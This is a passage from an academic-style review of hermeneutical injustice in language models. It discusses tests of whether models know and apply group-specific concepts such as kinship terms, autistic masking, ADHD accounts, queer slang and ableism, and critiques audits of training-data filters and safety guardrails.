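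Bella and colleagues call this language modeling bias, meaning that a system's design makes it handle some languages less precisely or efficiently than others. They measure it by dividing the standard deviation of a system's performance across languages by its average performance, so equal performance gives 0. They tested Google Translate on 50 English sentences about relatives and, for each language, averaged the distance in meaning between the translated word and the correct one. Larger distances are worse errors. The average distance was 0.34 for Russian, 0.38 for Japanese, 0.90 for Korean, 1.06 for Hungarian and 1.12 for Mongolian. The mean of these scores is 0.76 and their standard deviation is 0.37, which gives a bias of 0.49.

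Like the counterfactual gap, this number measures inequality rather than quality. It would be 0 for a system that translated equally badly into every language. If the Russian errors disappeared and nothing else changed, it would rise to 0.70, even though no speaker would be worse off.

One of the translation errors is a failure to use a concept rather than the absence of one. Given the sentence "My brother is three years younger than me," translation tools produced Hungarian that means "My elder brother is three years younger than me." Hungarian has a word for a brother of any age, *fiútestvér*, but it is rare, and the tools used the more common word that means "elder brother." Bella and colleagues note that the tools have since begun to list correct translations as second or third alternatives, so they can evidently produce the right words but rank them too low.

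Most language models have no fixed list of meanings like the rice database's, so what they lack depends more on their training data. A model may lack a concept entirely if the community that uses it is very small, passes it on by word of mouth, or keeps it private. Medina, drawing on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, describes Black women in the United States who discussed sexuality in safe, intimate settings but kept silent about it in public, partly to protect themselves. Concepts from such conversations may never reach a training set. If people have written about a concept at length, a large model can probably define it, and is more likely to fail by leaving it out or misapplying it. A handful of cases can't show how common these failures are, but a researcher who tested only for absence would miss most of what the philosophers since Fricker have described.

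Poor output alone rarely reveals its cause. Bella and colleagues warn that the cause may be a system's design, which only a redesign can fix, or its training data, which developers can supplement. They computed the bias of five language models that answered questions in 12 languages, and it fell from 0.31 in the smallest version of Google's PaLM to 0.05 in PaLM 2. But because the models were trained on different data, the comparison provides little evidence about their design.

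### Erasure by omission

A model might also cause people to gradually lose concepts they already have, which is the "generative hermeneutical erasure" mentioned earlier. Mollema (2025), who proposed the term in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, argues that models repeat the ways of thinking most common in their training data, marginalize rarer ones, and present the result as objective. People who come to rely on models for learning and explanation may then stop using the rarer ones.

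The main example, which Mollema presents as hypothetical, concerns the Akan people of West Africa. Four Akan concepts have no direct equivalent in Western thought: *okra*, which gives life to the body; *sunsum*, an unperceived principle that activates a person; *mogya*, blood as the social nature of a human being; and *ntoro*, a spiritual inheritance from the father. On July 7, 2025, Mollema asked ChatGPT four questions, one for each concept: what gives the body life, what motivates people, why humans are social, and how a father influences his children.

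According to Mollema, no answer refers to any of the four concepts, because Western biology, Christianity and popular culture dominate. Mollema accepts that a model can define the Akan words but considers this irrelevant, since the model uses them to explain things only when asked.

This describes non-use well, but it is weak evidence that anything went wrong. The questions give no sign that an Akan person is asking, and Mollema does not think a model should answer in Akan terms by default. A short reply to an anonymous question has to leave out nearly every tradition. The evidence would be stronger if a user said she was Akan and asked how her late father still shapes her, and the model discussed genes and upbringing but never mentioned *ntoro*. Researchers could attribute the same question to users from several traditions and compare how often the model used each tradition's concepts.

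Erasure is also a change in people over time, so four answers from one day cannot show it. To detect it, researchers would have to follow Akan speakers for years and check whether heavy users of models stop using these concepts sooner than otherwise similar people.

Mollema's other example is a refusal by the Chinese model DeepSeek, which replied that it could not answer when reporters asked about the dissident artist Ai Weiwei. Ai is a person rather than a concept, but this case is closer than the Akan one to what Pohlhaus calls willful. The reply does not read like ignorance, and DeepSeek's developers were the willful ones if they trained the model to avoid the subject.

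Mollema also considers the objection that dominant and marginalized people share most of their everyday concepts. Both know, for instance, that a fuel gauge on "E" means it is time to buy gas. Mollema replies that being common keeps these concepts safe, and that the danger is to concepts with no counterpart elsewhere. A fair test should therefore use concepts that mainstream vocabulary cannot easily replace. If a near-synonym would do just as well, substituting it does the speaker little harm.

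### A graded test

Mollema's questions test whether a model can define a concept and whether it uses the concept unprompted, but nothing in between. A test with intermediate steps could show where a model fails. For example, many autistic people use "masking" to mean hiding their autistic traits to pass as non-autistic. Suppose an autistic woman writes that she rehearses small talk before every meeting, forces herself to make eye contact, and sits on her hands so nobody sees them move. Her colleagues find her easygoing, and she goes to bed at seven.

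| Step | What the model receives | What it would show to pass this step and fail the next |
|---|---|---|
| Define the term | "What do autistic people mean by masking?" | The model can repeat a definition but cannot recognize a case |
| Pick it from options | The woman's account, with a choice of masking, social anxiety, introversion or grief | It recognizes the concept only when someone offers it |
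| Produce it | The account, with "Is there a word for this?" | It can connect the experience to the term, but does not do so unless asked for a word |
| Apply it unprompted | The account, with "Why am I so tired after work?" | It applies the term to cases that do not fit |
| Withhold it | An account by an autistic man who is tired because his baby cries all night | This is the last step |

For users, the most serious case may be a model that can produce the term but does not apply it unprompted. A woman who has never heard of masking does not know there is a word to ask for, so she would get tips on sleep and caffeine from a model that could have told her that many other people share her experience and have a name for it. Her position is close to Wood's before Wood met the women's group, except that the model she is using already has the concept she lacks.

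If a model can't define the term, that would suggest it lacks the concept, but it might know the concept by another name, such as "camouflaging," so researchers should try several. Medina warns against tying understanding too closely to labels, because women abused by their partners tried to express what was happening to them long before anyone spoke of "domestic violence." A model could likewise show that it understands masking without using the word, by telling the woman that hiding her natural reactions all day takes great effort and suggesting that she find places where she doesn't have to. If it instead said "You are masking" and recommended more practice at eye contact, it would be using the word without understanding what it implies for her. Raters should therefore score whether a reply uses the word separately from whether it draws the right conclusions.

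The raters and the people who write the accounts should be autistic. Otherwise the answer key might contain the kind of distortion Drury describes, and a model could earn full marks for repeating it. Autistic people will not always agree, so researchers should report how often the raters disagreed and drop accounts on which they were evenly split.

Even when the concept of masking fits, the person may want practical help first, so the best reply doesn't always mention it. Researchers could also ask autistic readers to answer the same accounts as they would answer a friend, and use their replies as a benchmark. If 70% of those replies mention masking, a model that mentions it in 65% of its replies is close to the benchmark, while one that mentions it in 20% is well below it.

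The last step guards against favoring a model that mentions masking whether or not it is relevant. Suppose researchers use 50 accounts that fit the concept and 50 that do not. One model mentions masking in 45 of the fitting accounts and 40 of the others, and a second model in 35 and 5. The second model distinguishes the two groups better, because its rate is 60 percentage points higher for accounts that fit, compared with 10 points for the first. A test that used only the fitting accounts would favor the first model, by 90% to 70%. An autistic user whose every complaint brings up masking might reasonably feel that the model was responding to their diagnosis instead of what they said.

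Some models may name any kind of experience less often when they aren't asked to. To allow for this, researchers could run the same steps with a mainstream concept such as stage fright. Suppose a model produces "stage fright" on request for 95% of fitting accounts and applies it unprompted to 75%, while the figures for masking are 90% and 30%. The drop is 20 points for stage fright and 60 for masking, so this general tendency would explain only about a third of the drop for masking.

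### Separating non-use from distortion

A model that fails to apply a concept unprompted may offer no interpretation or a wrong one. These failures could have different remedies, so they need separate tests.

Researchers can test for non-use by giving the model the word. The woman now writes, "I mask all day at work and have nothing left for my family." If the model draws the right conclusions from this but not from her original account, it had only failed to apply the concept unprompted, and a user who knows the term can get a good answer by using it. If the model still treats her problem as shyness and advises her to go to more parties, supplying the term does not help her, and the model is responding like Medina's unsympathetic hearers, who reinterpret harassment as flirting.

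Distortion requires a different experiment because Falbo makes a causal claim. The golden-boy image helped produce the failure to apply the concept "rapist," even though a man's swimming talent has no bearing on whether he committed an assault. Researchers can test for a similar effect with two versions of an account that differ in one irrelevant detail. In one version, the woman adds that she has many friends, and in the other that she has many books. If a model mentioned masking in 60% of replies to the version with books but only 25% of replies to the version with friends, the gap would suggest that an image of autistic people as loners interferes with the concept. Autistic raters should first confirm that neither detail changes whether the concept fits.

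An identity cue can play the same role. Falbo points out that American media routinely call Muslim men who attack civilians terrorists, but tend to attribute nearly identical attacks by white, non-Muslim men to mental illness or a bad childhood. Researchers could ask a model to summarize each of two reports of an attack, with the same method, victims and political motive, that differ only in the attacker's identity. The difference in how often the summaries call the attack terrorism would measure how unequally the model applies a concept it has.

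Distortion can also look like testimonial injustice. Falbo argues that when people would not apply the concept of rape to Turner, Miller lost credibility as well. If a model assigns a low probability to a woman's report that a star athlete assaulted her, it may be discounting her word, or its associations may keep it from applying the concept to someone like him. To distinguish these, researchers could replace her report with a description of what a security camera recorded. If the model still does not call the act an assault, low credence in her testimony cannot be the reason.

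### Whether the model has the concept at all

None of these tests proves that a model has or lacks a concept. Falbo gives the example of someone who knows what a fruit is but does not realize that an avocado is one. If having a concept required applying it correctly every time, people would have very few concepts. A model that never mentions masking unprompted might therefore still have the concept. Conversely, a model that lacks the concept could pass every step because phrases such as "force myself to make eye contact" often appear near the word "masking" in its training text. Mollema, following the philosopher Luciano Floridi, considers it a category mistake to credit AI with genuine comprehension, and on that view no result could show that a model understands masking.

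Whether a model applies a concept matters more to its users than whether it possesses the concept. The investigator denied Wood's claim because of the conclusion he drew from her words. If he had known the concept of sexual harassment but never thought to apply it to her case, she would still have lost her insurance. Mollema likewise holds that the taxonomy does not depend on whether AI systems have minds. Saying that a model "lacks" a concept can then be shorthand for its failure to apply the concept where people need it.

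Whether a model possesses a concept still matters in practice, because it affects how far a test result will generalize. A model that responds only to stock phrases would pass a test full of them but fail people who describe the experience in their own words. Researchers can check for this by including accounts from people who do not know the term "masking" and by testing in several languages. Falbo also cites Sally Haslanger's view that two people can share a concept but differ in how readily they apply it and which inferences they draw from it directly. A graded test can record such differences in a model's output without settling whether there is any understanding behind them.

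The step at which a model fails also suggests a remedy. If the model cannot define a concept under any name, developers probably need to find text by the people who use that concept. If it can produce the term on request but never applies it unprompted, more definitions are unlikely to help. Developers might do better to train the model on good replies to people who describe the experience without naming it.

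## Tests of whether models know and use a group's concepts

Recent experiments cover parts of the graded test, using kinship terms, emotion words, accounts of ADHD, queer slang and the concept of ableism. A model's failure in one of these experiments is evidence of hermeneutical injustice only if the concept it handles poorly names a significant experience and belongs to a group that others have kept from shaping shared concepts. Few of the experiments meet both conditions.

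### Choosing a kinship term and writing one

Hindi has separate words for a father's elder brother (*tau*) and younger brother (*chacha*), while in English both are "uncle." *Recognized but Not Produced* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) tested whether models can use such terms in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The test covered 25 family relations, and two native speakers of each language checked the expected words. Five open-weight models then wrote birthday greetings and wedding invitations to each relative.

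Some prompts described the relative vaguely, as in "my uncle," and others gave the exact relation, as in "my father's elder brother." The models responded to each of 300 prompts three times, producing 4,500 messages in total. The main results come from the 462 messages per model whose prompts gave the exact relation. A program counted a message as correct if it contained an accepted form of the right term in the right script. Two of the models also took a multiple-choice test, picking each term from four options.

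| Model | Chose the right term | Wrote the right term |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | Not tested | 72.29% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Not tested | 48.70% |
| Sarvam-M | Not tested | 40.48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.67% | 36.00% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.92% | 24.24% |

GPT-OSS-120B left two of the 77 multiple-choice questions blank, and its figures in the table exclude those items. Across all 77 items, it wrote the right term in 35.06% of messages.

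Pardasani and Singh describe the difference between the columns as a gap between test formats, not as proof that the models know the terms. A multiple-choice question displays the answer, and a model can often find it by elimination. In the Tamil question on the word for a father's younger brother, three of the four options were words for women, but GPT-OSS-120B still chose one of them, the word for a husband's sister. They suggest adding a condition in which the model is given the correct term and has to use it in a message. This would separate trouble finding the word from trouble writing it.

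Some messages failed because they were in the wrong script. Llama-3.3-70B chose the right term in every Korean question, but none of its 162 Korean messages contained any Korean letters. It spelled Korean in the Latin alphabet and added notes in English. GPT-OSS-120B did not have this problem, since all 300 of its failed messages contained text in the right script.

The string matching also causes errors. The Korean word for a maternal grandmother, *oe-halmeoni*, contains the word for a paternal one, *halmeoni*, so a message to a paternal grandmother passes even if it uses the maternal word. A message to a maternal grandmother passes only if it contains *oe-halmeoni*, but many Koreans call both grandmothers *halmeoni* when speaking to them, so the program may have rejected some natural messages. Pardasani and Singh acknowledge that their lists may leave out current usage, and they have not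 yet had speakers check a sample of the messages.

Other failures look like real mistakes. GPT-OSS-120B used *dadiji*, the Hindi word for a father's mother, when the prompt asked for a mother's mother. About 52% of the five models' failures contained a different kinship term from the list. The models may not have confused the terms in all of these cases, because 31% of the correct messages also contained an extra term, perhaps in an explanation or a mention of another relative.

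In Hindi, the models wrote terms for the father's side of the family correctly more often than terms for the mother's side, by 43 percentage points on average. The difference was 90 points for GPT-OSS-120B and only 3 for GLM-5.1. In Tamil the difference averaged 9 points even though four of the five pairs use the same word for both sides, so chance and scoring errors alone can produce a difference of that size.

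On Fricker's account, none of these failures is hermeneutical injustice. Hindi speakers have the word *tau* (father's elder brother) and understand one another when they use it, and the user who asks for the greeting knows which relative it is for. A nephew who sends his *tau* a card addressed to his father's younger brother may be embarrassed, but he has not lost the means to understand an important part of his life. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* defines hermeneutical injustice more broadly, as occurring whenever a language's training data lack the words its speakers need. That definition would cover the kinship failures if missing data caused them, but it drops Fricker's requirement that the gap result from a group's exclusion.

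### Finding words that another language lacks

Kinship is convenient to study because linguists can list the possible relations and check which ones each language has a word for, but there is no agreed list of emotions. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, developed a method that can find lexical gaps from two lists of words. They define a lexical gap as a concept that one language expresses in a single word and another does not, such as the German *Schadenfreude*, joy at another's misfortune.

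The method relies on embeddings, the long lists of numbers with which a language model represents pieces of text, such as a word in a sentence. Words that people use in similar ways tend to get similar numbers, so one can picture them as points in space, with similar meanings close together. In a model trained on Korean and English, a Korean word should lie near its English translation. If it has no translation, even the nearest English word should be some distance away.

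Jung and colleagues put Korean and English emotion adjectives into the sentence "I am X," written in each adjective's own language, and extracted their embeddings from five bilingual models. They measured each Korean word's similarity to its nearest English neighbor, correcting for words that lie close to almost everything, and then did the same from English to Korean. A statistical classifier converted these similarities into a probability that each word was a gap.

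They validated the method on a hand-made dataset that marks which words lack a translation. It supplied 19 gaps among 228 Korean words and 27 among 262 English words. The classifier assigned a probability above 50% to 18 of the 19 Korean gaps and 26 of the 27 English ones. It missed the English word "lovesick," possibly because that is a compound. It also missed a Korean word with two meanings, only one of which lacks an English equivalent.

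It was worse at telling gaps from ordinary words. Given a random gap and a random ordinary word, it assigned the gap the higher probability 81% of the time in Korean and 76% in English, where guessing would achieve 50%. These rates imply many false alarms. The Korean classifier caught 18 gaps, so to score only 81% it must also have flagged at least 30 of the 209 ordinary words. Fewer than four in ten flagged words were therefore real gaps. Jung and colleagues intend the method as a first filter, before bilingual experts check the results. The number of gaps caught also depends on a setting that they chose after trying eight values on the same words. With some of the other values, the classifier caught only 11 of the 19 Korean gaps.

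A lexical gap doesn't show that anyone was excluded. Korean needs more than one word for "lovesick," but that doesn't wrong Korean speakers. The definition also fits Fricker's main example badly. "Sexual harassment" is a phrase, so if another language had a single word for it, English would count as having a gap even after Carmita Wood's group had named the concept.

The method could still give researchers a list of concepts to investigate. They would then need to learn who uses each concept, and whether its absence elsewhere harms anyone. Jung and colleagues cite a 2025 study that comes closer to showing a harm of this kind. It found that models trained mainly on English struggled to respond appropriately to situations involving Korean emotions for which English has no word.

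### Concepts that resist translation

Hsieh and Lian (2026) argue in *Language Unalignability* that some concepts have no faithful translation. One example is the Mandarin expression *xīn kǔ le*, which people use to acknowledge someone's hard work. "Good job" is a possible translation, but the Mandarin also conveys social rank and a sense of owing something in return, which vary with the situation.

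Hsieh and Lian represent a concept as a cloud of embeddings, one for each occurrence of the word in a collection of texts. A faithful translation must match the center of the cloud and preserve its internal arrangement, so that uses that are close together in one language stay close in the other. They call a concept unalignable with its supposed translation if no mapping between the two clouds can do both within a chosen tolerance. The result depends on the tolerance and on the model that produces the embeddings, and they accept that two models may give different results.

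Hsieh and Lian's evidence concerns whole languages rather than particular concepts. In one evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Flash translated ten sentences for each of 204 languages. Translation quality varied with a language's family and the amount of data available for it, but not significantly with its script. Hsieh and Lian take this as a sign that the structure of a language matters. But the analysis considered each factor separately, and languages in some families have much less data than others, so scarce data could explain part of the effect of family.

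A second study examined how nine models process Yami, the endangered language of the Tao, an Indigenous people of about 5,000 from Orchid Island in Taiwan. The researchers recorded the activity of the models' neurons (small computing units) on text in various languages. The patterns for Yami most resembled those for related languages such as Filipino and Cebuano. In principle, a developer might use this resemblance to improve translation.

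Hsieh and Lian tried to improve translation between Yami and Chinese by training the models on sentence pairs while restricting part of the training to neurons that a standard method identifies as specific to a language. They then repeated the training with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. In the cleanest test, using the selected neurons raised the translation score by an average of only 0.29 points (interval −0.82 to 1.24). They call this a representation–intervention gap because they found a language-specific pattern inside the models but could not make use of it with their intervention.

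This result comes from only nine models, so it doesn't prove that the selected neurons offer no advantage. Ordinary training without the restriction produced better translations, so the failure of this one technique does not show that models cannot learn Yami. The pattern may have little to do with which languages are related to Yami. Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, African languages unrelated to Yami, were about as close to it as its relatives, and distance from Yami rose steeply with the amount of text available in a language.

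The Tao are a much better candidate for a marginalized group than Hindi or Korean speakers as a whole. But the experiment scored translations in general and did not test any Tao concept. BETEL, a benchmark still in development, includes a dialogue about a Tao festival that tests whether a model recognizes what a listener's repeated pauses mean. Hsieh and Lian have not yet reported results from it.

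Their argument is stronger as a criticism of translated benchmarks. A test first written in English is unlikely to cover concepts that English speakers don't use, however many languages it is translated into. If the answer key also accepts only one translation, a model can get full marks for translating *xīn kǔ le* as "good job" in every situation. Hsieh and Lian recommend accepting different translations for different situations and allowing the answer that no faithful translation exists. A test of a group's concepts should also start from material that members of the group write in their own language.

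### Stories and explanations about ADHD

Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) can make it hard to concentrate, manage time and control impulses. In *How Could I Have Known?*, Ralph (2025) argues that some people with undiagnosed ADHD suffer hermeneutical injustice. They may spend years thinking they are lazy or careless because they lack the concept that would explain their difficulties. This is a significant experience, and if Ralph is right, they lack the concept partly because their group is excluded.

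Two small studies, both bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology, explicitly test for hermeneutical injustice in GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In the first, *Unheard and Misunderstood*, Zhang (2025) had the model write first-person posts as six invented people with ADHD, including a tattoo artist and a retired man. The posts covered relationships, daily life, work or study, and diagnosis, and the model answered each prompt three times. Zhang then compared them with Reddit posts by people with ADHD, using categories drawn from the literature on epistemic injustice.

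| Category | Meaning | What Zhang found in GPT-4o's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of naming | The person has no words for the experience | Nothing |
| Truncated subjectivity | The person becomes an object of analysis instead of a narrator | Calm stories that move from problem to insight to resolution |
| One-way definition | An official description crowds out other explanations | The same few symptoms for everyone, with causes inside the person |
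| Illocutionary disablement | Hearers treat the person's words as if nobody had spoken | Experiences that serve mainly to teach a lesson |
| Skewed style replacement | Conventional language replaces the person's own | Hopeful endings and stock images such as rollercoasters |

One Reddit user had spent ten years asking a health provider for an evaluation and was furious at having to "sit and suffer" for so long. A 52-year-old character written by GPT-4o, also diagnosed late, called the news "bittersweet" and felt hopeful about the future. Another Reddit user blamed problems at work on colleagues who made false complaints, whereas an office worker written by GPT-4o blamed a "constant whirlwind of thoughts."

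These clear contrasts have several possible causes. People often post on a forum because they are upset, and Zhang selected posts partly for their narrative depth. GPT-4o might also write equally tidy stories about moving house or breaking a leg. Without a comparison topic, Zhang's results cannot show that GPT-4o treats ADHD differently from other topics. Zhang, who does not have ADHD, also reports no check by a second coder. Some of the labels are also too strong. For example, illocutionary disablement happens to a speaker whom others ignore, but the tattoo artist whose story ends with a lesson is a character the model was asked to invent.

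Zhang attributes the absence of "lack of naming" to the training data, since a model can describe only experiences that people have already named. The prompts offer a simpler explanation. The prompt that Zhang prints tells the model to play a student who suspects "you might have ADHD," so the model already has the name. Researchers could test for the injustice that Ralph describes by using the unprompted step of the graded test with accounts of missed deadlines and lost keys that never mention ADHD.

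Zhang suspects that the hopeful tone comes from training on human feedback, because raters may prefer answers that sound safe and positive. Mockaitytė (2025) reviewed the literature in another thesis, *Unheard and Misunderstood*, and likewise warns that such training can suppress unusual ways of communicating. Neither thesis tested this explanation.

*Unequal Voices* (2025) includes the kind of comparison that Zhang's study lacks, though for queer people. It used a classifier to find the words most typical of Llama-3.3-70B's writing about different groups. In texts about housing, the words that most strongly indicated a queer person included "pronouns," "inclusivity" and "discrimination." For people with another stated identity, they included "police," "fitness" and "noisy." The model apparently can use concepts that matter to queer people, but uses them so readily that it writes less about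 ordinary life. In the graded test, this would be a failure to withhold a concept.

In the second Delft study, *Prompt Engineering for Hermeneutical Justice in LLMs* (Sankara Subramanian Lakshmi, 2025), seven adults with ADHD rated GPT-4o's explanations. Each person read answers to one of three questions, such as why many adults with ADHD struggle to keep a job. The model had answered each question in three ways: directly, after considering a broader question, and in the role of a person who thinks slowly and carefully. Participants rated the answers from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely") on four proxies for hermeneutical justice. The table shows the median ratings.

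| Method | Intelligibility | Fit with lived experience | Recognition of structural barriers | Expression style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Broader question first | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Careful persona | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The direct answers scored lowest on structural barriers, such as inflexible schools and workplaces. One participant complained that the answers focused on the individual instead of on outside factors that people with ADHD can hardly control. Another, who has inattentive ADHD, did not recognize themselves in descriptions of impulsive behavior. Zhang, using a different method, also found that GPT-4o located causes inside the person.

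With seven participants, each median is one person's rating, and a different group could easily have ranked the methods differently. All seven were students or recent graduates aged 18 to 26, so the question about keeping a job may have meant little to some. Sankara Subramanian Lakshmi concludes that every method dealt inadequately with structural barriers, but the careful persona's median rating was 4, which means "mostly." The thesis also acknowledges as a limitation that the proxies came from the literature and not from people with ADHD.

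Ratings of single answers may be the wrong kind of evidence. In a companion thesis, *Incorporating User Feedback into Post-Training LLM Improvement to Promote Hermeneutical Justice*, Turgut (2025) tried out a feedback form with eight people with ADHD. Turgut argues that users cannot flag hermeneutical injustice in one response, because the injustice results from many inaccurate responses that shape shared knowledge over time. On this view, Sankara Subramanian Lakshmi measured whether answers were clear, accurate and respectful, which matters to users, but a low score would at most indicate something that could contribute to an injustice.

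### Queer slang and ableism

*Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (Denitto and Savoldi, 2026) tested a larger vocabulary of 77 slang terms that queer people use. The test used 1,024 sentences containing these terms from Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang. Four models defined each term, with or without the sentence and with or without being told that the term was queer slang.

Automatic scores barely distinguished the models, so the researchers also read 200 of the definitions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given only the term, 70% of its definitions were correct. When it was also given the sentence containing the term and told that the term was queer slang, all of its definitions were correct. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose from 64% to 90%, and the remaining 10% were partly correct.

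Many of the initial errors occur because the word has no context, so they don't show a gap in knowledge. Describing the animal is a sensible answer when a model is asked to define "bear" with no context, even though the test's correct answer was the sense that gay men use. Both models failed to define "lesbotorium" on its own but worked out its meaning from a sentence, so a correct definition in context doesn't prove that a model already knew the word.

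Queer people are a marginalized group, but only some of these terms name a significant experience. "Closeted" describes hiding one's sexuality or gender from others, which can affect a person's whole life. "Slay" and "bae," among the most frequent terms in the dataset, express approval and affection, and other communities use them too. Both models could define "coming out" without help, but they had subtler weaknesses, such as omitting that a term came from Black or Latinx queer communities.

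"Ableism," meaning prejudice or discrimination against disabled people, is the closest match to "sexual harassment" among the concepts in these tests. Disabled people and their allies developed it to name a wrong that many others took for granted. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four small, now old models (Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B) could apply the concept to sentences about autistic people. The answer key was 283 sentences on which two autistic graduate students agreed.

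The models often labeled a sentence ableist because it contained "aspie" or "autie," even when autistic people were using the word to describe themselves. They also missed the ableism in sentences that called autism a deficit or an illness, even after the researchers gave them 58 examples that people had labeled as anti-autistic. One writer said that being "very low on the scale" made them "basically normal." The human annotators labeled this ableist because it suggests that being more autistic makes a person less normal, but Mistral 7B did not.

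These models could recognize the vocabulary of autism without applying the concept of ableism correctly, the sort of failure Falbo and Drury describe in people. The prompt may have made this failure worse by asking for a label and an explanation of fewer than five words, which left little room to consider who was speaking or why. The leading models of late 2026 may not make the same mistakes.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) uses 400 items to test whether models recognize constraints that underprivileged people face but do not state. Its researchers tested 15 models and found what they call a "Comprehension-Capability Gap." They suggest that the digital divide includes a failure to recognize how such people live. The benchmark covers significant experiences and disadvantaged groups, but a failure need not involve a missing concept, because a model may overlook a constraint that everyone already has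 the words for, such as the lack of a bank account.

Even when researchers choose the right group and the right concept, there may be no single correct answer. For *DisaBench* (2026), annotators with different disabilities judged three models' responses to 175 prompts. They disagreed systematically about what counted as harmful, especially pity, erasure and the denial of rights. Rizvi and colleagues kept only the sentences on which their two autistic annotators agreed, which makes the answer key more consistent but removes the cases that autistic people dispute.

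Researchers could keep those cases and compare a model with each annotator separately. Suppose two disabled annotators agree with each other on 70% of responses, and a model agrees with each of them on 68%. The model agrees with them nearly as often as they agree with each other, but would seem to fail almost a third of the time if scored against either one alone. If it agreed with one on 80% and the other on 56%, the average would be the same, but the model would reproduce one person's understanding of ableism much more closely than the other's.

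## Which groups are left out of the data models learn from

Fricker argues that the concept of sexual harassment was missing because women had little part in the professions that shape shared concepts. A language model's nearest equivalent to those professions is its training text. If a group wrote little of that text, or developers discarded what it wrote, its members had little influence on the concepts the model uses. A group's exclusion from training data could therefore serve as a measure of hermeneutical marginalization. It would measure a possible cause of hermeneutical injustice, whereas tests on finished models check for the conceptual gap itself.

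Most developers train on a crawl of the open web that overlaps with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). A small minority of internet users wrote most of this material, and educated people from rich Western countries are overrepresented among them. Developers then filter out pages they consider harmful or low in quality. A group may be missing because its members published little online or because filters removed what they published.

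### An audit of filters and guardrails

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four such filters on sentences from about 103,000 English pages in Common Crawl. Two are word lists, Hatebase for slurs and the Shutterstock list for sexual vocabulary. The other two, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, are small models that detect toxic or abusive text. They also tested three guardrails, models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for unsafe content: Llama-Guard from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba, and MD-Judge from academic research.

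The table shows the percentage of sentences mentioning each group that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Shutterstock list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Dolma | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
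| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

For comparison, Llama-Guard flagged 26.2% of the sentences that mentioned other regions. Stranisci and colleagues' own figures show that Hatebase and Dolma flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and that HateBERT flagged almost nothing. These results contradict their conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalized groups.

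The large differences come from the filter that uses a list of sexual words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) traces this list to a search engine, whose developers wanted to avoid suggesting offensive words to users. The developers of C4, a well-known training set, later used it to drop every page that contained one of the words. Since "sex" is on the list, the filter could remove a page about sex education or sex discrimination along with the pornography.

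### What the percentages are percentages of

According to their description of the method, Stranisci and colleagues computed each group's rates only on the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. If so, the sexual-word list would remove 48.5% of the cisgender mentions in those sentences, not 48.5% of all cisgender mentions.

The published rate counts only flagged sentences, so a group with a higher rate can still lose less text. Suppose, as an invented example, that a crawl contains 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters flag 100 sentences about the first group and 40 about the second, and the sexual-word list accounts for 50 and 30 of these. The list's rate among flagged sentences is 50% for the first group and 75% for the second, but its rate among all sentences is 5% for the first and 3% for the second.

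The published figures do not quite fit the stated method either. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions would add up to at least 100%, but they add up to 77.3%. The rates can't have been calculated over all sentences, though, because when Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied the same sexual-word list to the same Common Crawl snapshot in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, it removed only 1.6% to 4.2% of mentions of named people. So most of the sentences in the new audit must be ones that a filter had flagged.

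This also weakens the guardrail results, which Stranisci and colleagues present as a second round of suppression. The guardrails agreed with the sexual-word list much more than with the other filters. If a larger share of transgender mentions than cisgender mentions entered the sample because of a sexual word, the guardrails would flag more of them for the same reason, even if they treated transgender and cisgender people alike.

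The earlier study suggests that quality filters cause most of the exclusion. Stranisci and Hardmeier also built two of these, one that keeps pages resembling Wikipedia and one that keeps pages Reddit users have recommended. They removed between 11% and 45% of mentions, far more than any harm filter, and removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women. The Reddit-based filter removed 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women. The new audit did not test any quality filters.

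The regional result also relies on a limited sample of 9,975 sentences from 17 regions, seven of which had fewer than 50 sentences each. The rates for Central America imply at least about 450 sentences, which would be enough if they were independent. But 99.3% of them contain a word from the sexual list, so many may come from pornographic or escort sites, perhaps from only a few such sites. Hundreds of similar sentences from one site provide little more evidence than one sentence. Stranisci and colleagues resampled whole documents to allow for this when they measured agreement between systems, but their intervals for the regions treat every sentence as independent.

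### What two annotators can establish

Two linguistics students interning with the research team read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement. Two people who each keep nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they decide at random. If *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *e* is the rate expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here the expected rate is about 72%, so the students' agreement was 13 points above chance out of a possible 28, which gives a kappa of 0.46.

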